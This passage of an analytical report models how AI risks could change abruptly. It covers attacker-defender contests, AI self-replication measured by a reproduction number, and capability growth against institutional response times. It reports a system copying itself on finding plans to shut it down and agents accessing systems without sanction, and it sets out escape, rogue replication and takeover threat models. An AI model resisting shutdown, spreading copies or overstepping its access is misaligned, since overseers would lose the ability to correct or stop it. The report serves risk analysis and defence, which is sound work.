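| Most of nine | 0.43 | 2.3 | 5.4-fold |
| All nine | 3.4 | 85 | 25-fold |

Having several fronts narrows the transition under all three rules, because good and bad luck on different fronts partly cancel out. The effect is largest when a majority decides the result. As with repeated attempts, it weakens if the fronts share a cause of success or failure. If all nine use the same software and the same flaw exposes them all, they behave like a single front. If harm adds up across the fronts, the attacker's expected share of them is *p*, so having several fronts does not narrow the transition.

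This calculation also fixes each side's strength on each front, but real opponents can shift resources between fronts. Game theorists study how they do this in Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited resources among several battlefields. In the classic version, whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) presents Tullock's formula as an alternative that suits cybersecurity investment, where protection increases gradually with spending.

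The best division of forces depends on *m*. According to *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (2012), earlier studies found that with *m* = 1 and simultaneous battles, both sides do best by spreading their strength evenly. The paper itself analyzes a game in which teams of gladiators fight one pair at a time. If the stronger gladiator always wins, the stronger team should put all its strength into a single fighter, which guarantees a win.

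Attackers who can concentrate their strength are a particular problem for defenders who have to protect everything. If the defenders spread their strength evenly over nine sites and cannot move it in time, an attacker with a ninth of their total strength has an even chance of winning at any one site. The danger therefore arrives earlier, but the transition from likely defeat to likely victory for the attacker is no narrower.

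Winning one fight can also make the next easier to win. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) models fights in which the winner ends up with both sides' resources. Suppose an attacker meets ten defenders in turn, each as strong as the attacker was at the start, and *m* = 5. If the attacker gains nothing from winning, its chance of beating all ten is about 0.1%. If it can use everything it captures, it has a 50% chance of winning the first fight, 97% the second and more than 99% each one after that. Its chance of beating all ten is then 48%, and it almost always either loses the first fight or wins them all. An AI system that could run on captured computers might benefit this way, but only if it could put them to use before the next defender reacted.

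### Strength as several abilities

All these calculations treat strength as one number. Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, analyzed battles from 1600 to 1973 as the result of material and non-material factors, and Jia and colleagues list morale, intelligence and logistics among the factors that matter in war but are hard to measure. An AI system might be much faster than its human opponents but have far less physical access, money or legal authority.

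If several abilities can substitute for one another, the transition is wider when only one of them improves. Suppose speed, knowledge and access each have an exponent of 2 in the formula. A 20% advantage in all three gives the attacker a 75% chance of winning, but a 20% advantage in speed alone gives it 59%. To raise its chance of winning from 10% to 90%, the attacker must roughly double its relative strength in all three or increase one of them ninefold.

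If the abilities an AI system needs cannot substitute for one another, the weakest one limits its chance of winning. That chance can rise sharply when the weakest ability improves, as a plan's chance of success does when it gains the one essential skill it lacked.

### When the weaker side declines to fight

A contest success function gives each side's chance of winning if both compete, but a side that expects to lose may prefer not to compete. In Hirshleifer's example using the difference form, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first spends about 66. The second does best to spend nothing, because it keeps a 6.7% chance of winning, or share of the prize, without any effort. In his model, when the stronger side's effort rises past a critical level, the weaker side's best response drops abruptly from substantial effort to none.

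An AI system that would lose everything by failing would not attempt attack at a 30% chance of success, but it might at 90%. With *m* = 5, its relative strength has to rise only 1.8-fold between those points. Waiting would not change how gradually its chance of winning rose, but people would see no contest until the system was likely to win, so the change they observed would be more sudden.

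## Self-sustaining replication and the reproduction number

An AI system that could not defeat its developer might still copy itself onto an outside computer, and that copy could then make others. Whether the copies keep spreading or die out depends mainly on the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new working copies that one copy produces before somebody shuts it down.

### What makes up R

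To reproduce, a copy has to obtain a computer powerful enough to run the model, pay for it or use it without paying, and install a copy that works, all before its own shutdown. A simple formula combines these parts:

*R* = attempts per day × chance of obtaining a computer × chance of paying for it × chance that the new copy works × days before shutdown

Suppose a copy makes one attempt a day, and the three chances are 25%, 80% and 50%. It then produces a new copy every ten days on average. *R* is 0.9 if copies last nine days and 1.1 if they last eleven.

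Because the parts are multiplied together, modest gains compound. If the three chances and the lifetime all rise by 10%, *R* rises by 46%, enough to take it from 0.7 to just above 1. But one part near zero keeps *R* near zero, however good the others are. Improving one part can also worsen another. A copy that steals computing power avoids paying for it, but the theft may get it shut down sooner.

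*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) states the same condition in terms of gains and losses. If each success adds one agent and 5% of agents are lost in the time an attempt takes, the population grows when more than 5% of attempts succeed. Crawley and Tanaka count any AI system that joins the population, including one that was already running. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents recruited others this way without needing new hardware.

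### The fission analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, use the nuclear chain reaction to show how a smooth change can have a sharp effect. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they observe that adding a little uranium moves the multiplication factor, the equivalent of *R*, smoothly from just below one to just above one, and that the atoms split in the same way above and below one.

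Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to intelligence in general, citing as evidence that human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and otherwise very similar. This is more speculative, because nobody knows what quantity would have to pass what threshold. They say their wider argument does not depend on thresholds. The analogy fits copies of an AI system much better, because copies, like neutrons, can be counted, and each one either produces more or doesn't.

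### What happens on each side of the threshold

Mathematicians model this kind of spread as a branching process, in which each copy independently produces a random number of new ones, with an average of *R*. One copy has *R* offspring on average, *R*² in the next generation, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the average total, including the first copy, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

Every lineage then dies out sooner or later. If *R* is above 1, a lineage may still die out by bad luck while it is small. The chance that it never does depends on how much the number of offspring varies. The usual assumption is a Poisson distribution, which describes many independent opportunities with a small chance of success at each. A lineage survives if at least one offspring founds a surviving lineage, so the chance of survival, *s*, satisfies:

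*s* = 1 − exp(−*R* × *s*)

For a single release, these formulas and the corresponding one for the total number of copies give:

| *R* | Average total copies | Chance of 100 or more copies | Chance of never dying out | Generations needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost 0% | 0% | Never doubles |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2% | 0% | Never doubles |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7% | 0% | Never doubles |
| 1.1 | No limit | 19% | 18% | 7 |
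| 1.5 | No limit | 58% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 2 | No limit | 80% | 80% | 1 |

The final number of copies changes sharply at the threshold of *R* = 1, from limited to potentially unlimited. The chance that a single release survives rises more gradually, from 10% when *R* is about 1.05 to 90% when *R* is about 2.6.

Repeated releases narrow that transition, as repeated attempts do for other all-or-nothing outcomes. With 20 independent releases, it runs only from *R* = 1.003 to *R* = 1.06. At 1.1, the chance that at least one of the 20 survives is 98%, while at 0.99 every lineage eventually dies out, however many releases there are.

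*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of agents that start other agents. When each agent started an average of 0.9 others, no runs showed runaway growth. When the average was 1.1, 21% of runs did.

Survival is less likely if a few copies produce most of the offspring. Suppose that one copy in 100 finds a large store of unprotected computers and starts 110 copies, while the other 99 start none. *R* is still 1.1, but a single release has only about a 0.2% chance of lasting. Hundreds of releases might fail before one spread widely, and most of the failures would end with the first copy, without showing that a copy could start 110 others.

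### Speed and warning signs

Just above the threshold, the number of copies grows slowly from one generation to the next, but it can still grow quickly in real time if generations are short. At *R* = 1.1, doubling takes about seven generations, which is about ten weeks if a generation lasts ten days and about seven hours if it lasts an hour. At *R* = 2, doubling takes one generation.

People could see warning signs before *R* reaches 1, because large clusters of copies become more common as *R* rises. When *R* is 0.5, almost no release produces 100 copies. At 0.9, about one in 60 does, and at 0.99, about one in 14. Investigators could also estimate *R* from the average size of the clusters they find. If releases produce an average of five copies before dying out, *R* is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

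These warnings appear only if releases happen while *R* is below 1 and somebody finds the copies. The estimate will be too low if investigators miss part of each cluster. If a new model raises *R* from 0.5 to 1.5 in one step, clusters will not get gradually larger beforehand.

Cooperation between copies could also remove the warning. Crawley and Tanaka assume that agents working together succeed more often as their number grows, so *R* depends on the size of the population. In their example, 16 agents have a 10% chance of success in a joint attempt but need 20% to replace their losses, so *R* is 0.5. The population grows only above about 463 agents. With 10,000 agents, *R* is 1.4, even though no agent has become more capable.

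A small cluster would shrink in this model, so an evaluator who tested 16 agents would correctly find that they could not sustain themselves, but that finding would not apply to a much larger group. Crawley and Tanaka note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on hacking-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. They propose gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled environments while measuring how success changes.

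This simple theoretical model does not show that any real population is near such a threshold. It follows average growth, so it leaves out the chance events that decide whether small groups survive. The threshold of 463 is also very sensitive to how much agents gain from cooperating. In the example, each doubling of the group reduces the remaining chance of failure by about 2.4%. If the reduction were half as large, the threshold would be above 13,000.

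### Tests of the separate steps

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treated AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, whose 20 families of tasks cover nearly the same parts as the formula for *R*: obtaining computing power and money, obtaining a model's parameters, installing a copy on another computer, and keeping it running.

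*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families. This standard is generous, because a 7% chance of success per try meets it if the tries are independent.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence and undetected.

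An average over separate steps can also hide the weak ones. If a model completes each of four steps 60% of the time, it completes all four 13% of the time. If it completes two of them 90% of the time and the other two 30% of the time, the average is still 60%, but the chance of completing all four is 7%. The models AISI tested were similarly uneven. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running.

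### The dispute over a red line

Many statements on AI safety treat self-replication by AI systems as a red line. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, claimed that 11 of the 32 systems they tested could already replicate themselves. They gave each system ten trials and counted a trial as a success if a separate, running copy answered requests. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

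Pan and colleagues saw successes only in models that scored above 39 on a general benchmark. This pattern looks like an emergent ability, but the threshold may be less sharp than it appears. A system with a 10% chance of success on each trial would fail all ten trials 35% of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have been able to succeed occasionally.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, compared this work with RepliBench and judged that the two supported opposite conclusions. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication in models up to mid-2025 as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale.

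The results conflict less if we read them as measuring different parts of *R*. Pan and colleagues let each system copy itself to a computer it already had access to, so they mainly measured installation. RepliBench also tested whether models could obtain resources and keep a copy running. A system can be good at installation and still have an *R* near zero because it cannot obtain resources or keep its copies running. Pan and colleagues showed that some models could copy themselves, but not that the copies could sustain a growing population.

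### Whole chains of copies

Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, tested a longer part of the process in 2026. An agent had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model on it. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own parameters, which their developers keep private, so they installed an openly available Qwen model instead. Excluding runs in which a model refused, the results were:

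| Model that carried out the attack | Release | Successful installations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

All three Claude models gained full control of the server in nearly every run, so the improvement came from installing copies more reliably. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the model's parameters. Opus 4.5 usually transferred them, but only 23% of the copies it started answered requests, compared with 85% for Opus 4.6. The overall success rate jumped when the model became reliable at this last weak step.

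The success rate of the Claude models increased about fourteenfold in nine months. If everything else had stayed the same, *R* would have risen in proportion, enough to take it from 0.1 to about 1.4. *R* can therefore cross a threshold quickly even when no single improvement is hard to explain.

Some Qwen models could copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in a third of its runs, so each copy would have to attack more than three servers like those in the test before being shut down for *R* to exceed 1. In a separate demonstration, the model spread from one computer to three others in succession, across four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first prompt.

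Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to produce. Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues. A copy that lasted ten days could make about 240 one-hour attempts to copy itself, and *R* would exceed 1 if just over 0.4% of them succeeded.

That calculation assumes a constant supply of targets, which the experiment did not test. The researchers told the agents which server to attack, and the servers had flaws that were easy to exploit and no active defences. Outside the laboratory, a copy would have to find vulnerable servers with suitable processors, and such servers are still a small fraction of those on the internet. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle. The owner of an expensive server might also notice the unexplained use well before ten days had passed.

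None of these tests measured *R*, because none let copies search for their own targets while defenders tried to remove the copies. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not combine the necessary abilities over long periods in the real world. The chain of three copies shows that systems can combine some of these abilities under easy conditions.

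*R* also depends on whether copies try to reproduce. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts as of its 2025 report. But Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on another task encountered plans to shut it down and copied itself without an explicit instruction. A person could also tell a model to replicate, as Air and colleagues did, so a lack of spontaneous attempts gives limited reassurance about deliberate misuse.

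### Limited hardware

The number of available computers limits how large a population of copies can grow. Suppose that 100,000 machines could run the model, that copies choose targets at random, and that owners secure a machine after removing a copy. As the copies use up the vulnerable machines, *R* falls below 1 and the spread ends. The share of machines that a large outbreak reaches follows the same equation as the chance of survival, so the outbreak reaches about 18,000 machines if *R* starts at 1.1 and about 80,000 if *R* starts at 2.

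Above the threshold, the size of an outbreak therefore grows gradually with *R*, as premise 4 of the argument for reassurance would suggest. But even at *R* = 1.1, a large outbreak reaches almost 1,800 times as many machines as the average release at *R* = 0.9. If owners remove copies without fixing the flaw that let them in, copies can take over the same machines again. The share of machines running copies then settles at 1 − 1/*R*, which is about 9% at *R* = 1.1 and 50% at *R* = 2, until something else changes.

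The limit can change. Air and colleagues note that capable models are getting smaller and more servers have suitable processors, so the number of potential targets is likely to grow.

### Defenders who lower R

Defenders can bring *R* below 1 by weakening any one part of the process. A 10% reduction is enough at *R* = 1.1, and slightly more than half is enough at *R* = 2. They could fix a common flaw, check more carefully who rents computing power, or find copies sooner. Crawley and Tanaka assume a constant rate of loss for simplicity, but acknowledge that a larger population could be easier to detect, which would slow or stop the growth.

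The harm from a late response depends on how many copies already exist. If defenders bring *R* down to 0.9 when there are 1,000 copies, they and their descendants will still produce about 9,000 more before the last one disappears. Copies may also differ, for example in their instructions or tools. The kinds that reproduce fastest will gradually make up more of the population, which could raise *R* again without a new model.

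### Copies that survive without doing harm

*R* measures replication, not harm, so crossing *R* = 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. A population of copies could persist for years while doing little except using other people's computers and electricity. Harmful actions may even lower *R*, because they take time away from copying and give defenders a reason to look for the copies. A single copy that never reproduces could still do serious damage.

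A lasting population, however, can make repeated attempts with no developer able to stop them. If 1,000 copies each made one independent attempt a week, and each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 40%.

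## Speed of capability gains against speed of institutional response

Defenders can stop a population of AI copies by bringing *R* below 1, but the harm depends on how many copies exist when the defenders act. Timing matters for other dangers too. An institution's response lag is the time from the first sign of a dangerous capability to an effective countermeasure. A change is practically abrupt for the institution if the transition width, measured in time, is shorter than this lag.

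How sudden a capability gain is for an institution depends on how quickly that institution can respond. Suppose an AI system's chance of breaking into a certain kind of network rises from 10% to 90% in six months. A company that can strengthen its defences in two weeks can respond during the rise, but a legislature that needs two years to pass a law cannot.

The metric-artifact explanation has no bearing on this kind of abruptness, because competence can improve smoothly and still improve faster than institutions can act. Scoring a model's answers differently doesn't change how fast its successors improve or how long a law takes to pass.

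### Growth during a delay

A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) over a lag of *L* months. The table applies this to a 12-month lag. It also gives the transition width for a task of fixed length if the quantity is the time horizon, using Ord's assumption that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task:

| Doubling time | Growth over 12 months | Transition width for one attempt | Transition width for at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts |
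|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 31 months | 4.1 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 18 months | 2.4 months |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 13 months | 1.7 months |

Suppose an institution takes 12 months to respond and starts when the chance of success reaches 10%. If an attacker makes only one attempt, the institution would respond just in time, even at the fastest rate. If the attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts, the change is abrupt for that institution at all three rates.

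Institutions would have more time to respond under the S-shaped curve that METR fits to its results. With *β* = 1 and a doubling time of four months, the transition takes 25 months for one attempt and 18 months for 1,000 attempts. Ordinary tests may not show which curve is right, so an institution that faces repeated attempts may not know whether it has two months to respond or 18.

Under Ord's assumption, an institution that starts responding to a danger when a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, instead of 10%, gains exactly one doubling time. This is seven months at the slowest rate in the table but only about three at the fastest.

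### Measured doubling times

These rates come from tests on software tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, reported that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. In a January 2026 update, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months (196 days) for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In May, AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Claude Mythos Preview included.

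The 89-day doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave 109 days for the same period, while the new set of 228 gave 89. Doubling every 109 days means 10-fold growth in a year, compared with 17-fold for 89 days. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take eight hours or more.

AISI estimated the doubling time for hacking tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The February estimate did not depend on any single model, since leaving one out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. An official planning a year ahead would have expected 2.8-fold growth using the November estimate and 5.9-fold growth using the February one. AISI could not tell whether the even better results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

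Researchers know the rate of growth better than the level any particular model has reached. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used until mid-2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, models would take about 15 months to go from 5 hours to 66.

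*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. Allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task changed the doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of four months, this would shift the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months, but would not make the transition slower. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the doubling time itself.

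Equal multiples of the time horizon may also represent unequal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the fast growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through the easier range, but this cannot explain all of it. METR's January estimates were 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. Both are beyond the easier range, and they imply a doubling time of just under four months.

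The rate of capability gains may also change while an institution is still responding. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's index of benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

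If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and time horizons would grow 52-fold in a year instead of 8-fold. METR's finding is too uncertain to support that as a forecast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

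### Slower progress on real work

Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but it cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The best recent models were "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

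Models also do worse on ordinary office work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside AI companies. It finds that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

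A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or about 20 months at a doubling time of four months. If real-world ability grows as fast as benchmark ability, a dangerous capability would arrive about 20 months later in the real world than on benchmarks, but the transition would be just as short. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. In that case, the transition would also take longer.

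OpenAI's figures look different at lower rates of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed research tasks for its staff without help:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. So the length of task they completed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started to choose tasks that suited agents better. Naam's 80% horizon will matter more to an employer who needs dependable work, but an attacker who can tolerate repeated failures will care more about the length of task at which an agent succeeds occasionally, which grew quickly on OpenAI's tasks.

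### How long institutions take

Before a countermeasure can work, somebody has to notice the capability or incident, confirm it, decide what to do and do it. Noticing can take days or months. AISI caught its agents' unsanctioned activity after three days, while Anthropic found a January break-in only in August. OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company knew by August and reported it to the US government in September.

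Confirming a capability takes time even for specialists. METR says one time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because software breaks and people have to check the results for cheating. METR began investigating Anthropic on 12 August and published its report 12 weeks later.

How long it takes to act depends mostly on what has to change. AI companies have paused training or testing within days or weeks of discovering a problem, because they don't need anyone's permission to stop their own computers. Governments take longer. The European Union has postponed some of the duties in its AI Act, and Illinois's AI audits will not start until 2028. Building new defences can take longer still. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is developing an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

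The next table shows how much a capability would grow during some of these delays if it doubled every four months:

| Response | Time | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Halting AISI's hacking exercise | 3 days | 2% |
| Measuring one model's time horizon | At least 1 to 2 weeks | 4% to 8% |
| Investigating Anthropic's rate of progress | 12 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| Telling the government about the Medicare access | About 3 months | 1.7-fold |
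| Starting audits in Illinois, counted from December 2026 | At least 13 months | At least 9.5-fold |
| Building GCHQ's defence system | Perhaps 5 years | About 33,000-fold |

The figure for GCHQ is not a forecast, because nobody has good reason to expect 15 more doublings at the same rate. But it means the designers of a five-year project cannot know what kind of attacker the finished system will face.

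OpenAI's risk ratings give a sense of how much time defenders have. About seven months after the company rated a model's hacking ability as High, it rated one as Critical, the more dangerous level. An organization that began a year-long security programme when it learned of the High rating would have been little more than halfway through when OpenAI announced the Critical rating.

A company can pause quickly, but a pause is usually only part of a countermeasure. It stops that company's models from improving for a while, but does not affect models that other companies are training or that people already use. It helps most if the company and the people its models could harm use the time to finish slower work, such as repairing software.

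Some countermeasures also depend on millions of separate decisions. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December 2026 the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They can publish such advice in a day, but it protects people only once the owners of computers and websites replace their old encryption.

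### Commitments made in advance

An institution can shorten its lag by deciding beforehand what it will do. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to adopt specific safeguards if a model passes a specific test of dangerous capability. This avoids a delay while people argue about the response, but the safeguards still take time to build. The test must therefore detect the capability well below the dangerous level, for the same reason that Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer.

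Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and needs 12 months to secure its models. By the growth formula, it has to start when the horizon reaches 12 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 5 hours if it is four months, and 2.3 hours if it is 89 days. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so at a doubling time of four months this company could not have told whether it still had the 12 months it needed or the model had already passed 40 hours.

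Anthropic's experience shows how hard it can be to tell whether a condition has been met. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. It plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development by then. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR's best estimate for October was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

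The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. METR's estimates leave this uncertain. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so if overall progress was twice as fast, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast, slightly below the threshold. METR's range for the overall speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, also includes values above and below the threshold.

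A commitment can deal with measurement error by specifying what a company will do when the evidence is unclear. If the company acts only when it is confident that a model has crossed the threshold, measurement error will further delay its response. If it acts as soon as it can no longer rule out a crossing, it will sometimes pay for safeguards before it needs them. Acting early costs money and perhaps sacrifices some commercial advantage, so companies have a reason to wait unless a law or an outside evaluator holds them to the commitment.

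Outside evaluators already embedded in a company could save some of the weeks needed to arrange access and learn how its data works. Zvi reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of this. Embedded evaluators would speed up confirmation more than any later step, since a government would still have to act on their findings.

Slowing AI development would help in the same way as responding faster. Under the growth formula, if a capability took twice as long to double, the effect would be the same as halving the response lag. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it.

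### The argument that diffusion is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, however quickly models improve. They distinguish improvements in the technology from its diffusion, or spread into everyday use, which can go no faster than people and organizations change their habits, rules and equipment. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

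If they are right, governments would have as long to respond as AI takes to spread through hospitals, banks and armies, so the response lag should not be compared with a benchmark's doubling time. The evidence from Naam and Hong supports part of this argument, since organizations have less reason to hand work to models that fail at ordinary tasks.

This gives the most reassurance about the slow loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which requires institutions to delegate their work to AI systems. Institutions that take 20 years to delegate it have 20 years to notice the effects and change course, although competition could still push them in the wrong direction.

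The argument is much weaker for attacks. A hospital that uses AI for diagnosis has to satisfy regulators, train its staff and answer for mistakes, but a criminal who uses AI to hack the hospital does not. An AI system that tries to escape from its developer doesn't need outside customers. Attackers still need access to a capable model. Developers currently restrict access to the most capable hacking models, but AISI expects that access may spread over time, and it describes the present as a critical window for improving security.

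Slow diffusion can make the problem worse because it also delays defences. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for diagnosis may also take years to replace old software or install an AI system to monitor its network. If attackers adopt new tools in weeks while defenders take years, the attackers' relative strength can rise almost as fast as the models improve.

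## Whether gradual progress lets people learn before an irreversible failure

Even if every AI ability improves smoothly and institutions respond quickly, people still have to know which safeguards work, and engineers usually learn that from failures. This method stops working when a failure leaves nobody able to correct it. The first critical try is the first time an AI system is in a position where its misbehaviour would be irreversible. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether the failures of weaker systems can teach people enough before then.

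### Before and After

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before, when people can survive their mistakes, and After, when AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align a system Before, by giving it aims that are safe for people, and the alignment has to hold After.

The book's online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, argues that nobody can test this properly. It compares the problem to deciding whether to make your co-worker Bob dictator of your country by first making him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up or deny him the job. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament, so Bob's conduct in the town is poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

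Barak briefly reviewed the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) and objected that AI has improved continuously, with no sharp line between the two periods. Yudkowsky replied in the discussion below the review that people can observe their failures and learn from them on one side of the gap, while on the other "failure kills the observer". He argued that moving continuously from one side to the other does not remove the need to generalize across the gap.

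A made-up example shows why gradual progress may not help. A bookkeeper would steal from his employer only if he could take at least $1 million and disappear. He starts with control of $10,000, and the employer raises the amount by 10% a month for as long as he stays honest. After four years with a perfect record, he gets another 10% increase, which takes the amount past $1 million and gives him a reason to steal.

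Developers could try making a weaker system believe that it can take over and training it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on systems weak enough to be fooled. They add that being told about a weapon is different from building one and understanding it in detail. Developers might also study a system's internal workings and predict how it would behave with a real opportunity to take over. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI systems change as they become more capable, and nobody could test the theory on a system that had such an opportunity without risking a takeover.

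The supplement compares this to Newtonian mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. The only early signs of this failure were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a regulator would have stopped a profitable project over such an anomaly. But the example is less one-sided than they suggest, because astronomers found the anomaly from a safe distance, long before anyone needed the better theory.

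### One try at a large project

In May 2026 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence). His first example is the Viking 1 lander. NASA's engineers could not physically reach it on Mars, so they had designed it to accept software updates by radio. After six years they sent an update to protect its battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction. People who rely on retraining a misaligned AI system would face a similar problem if the system stopped them from doing so.

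His second example, the Mars Observer probe, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked into its pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but ground tests had not reproduced those 11 months.

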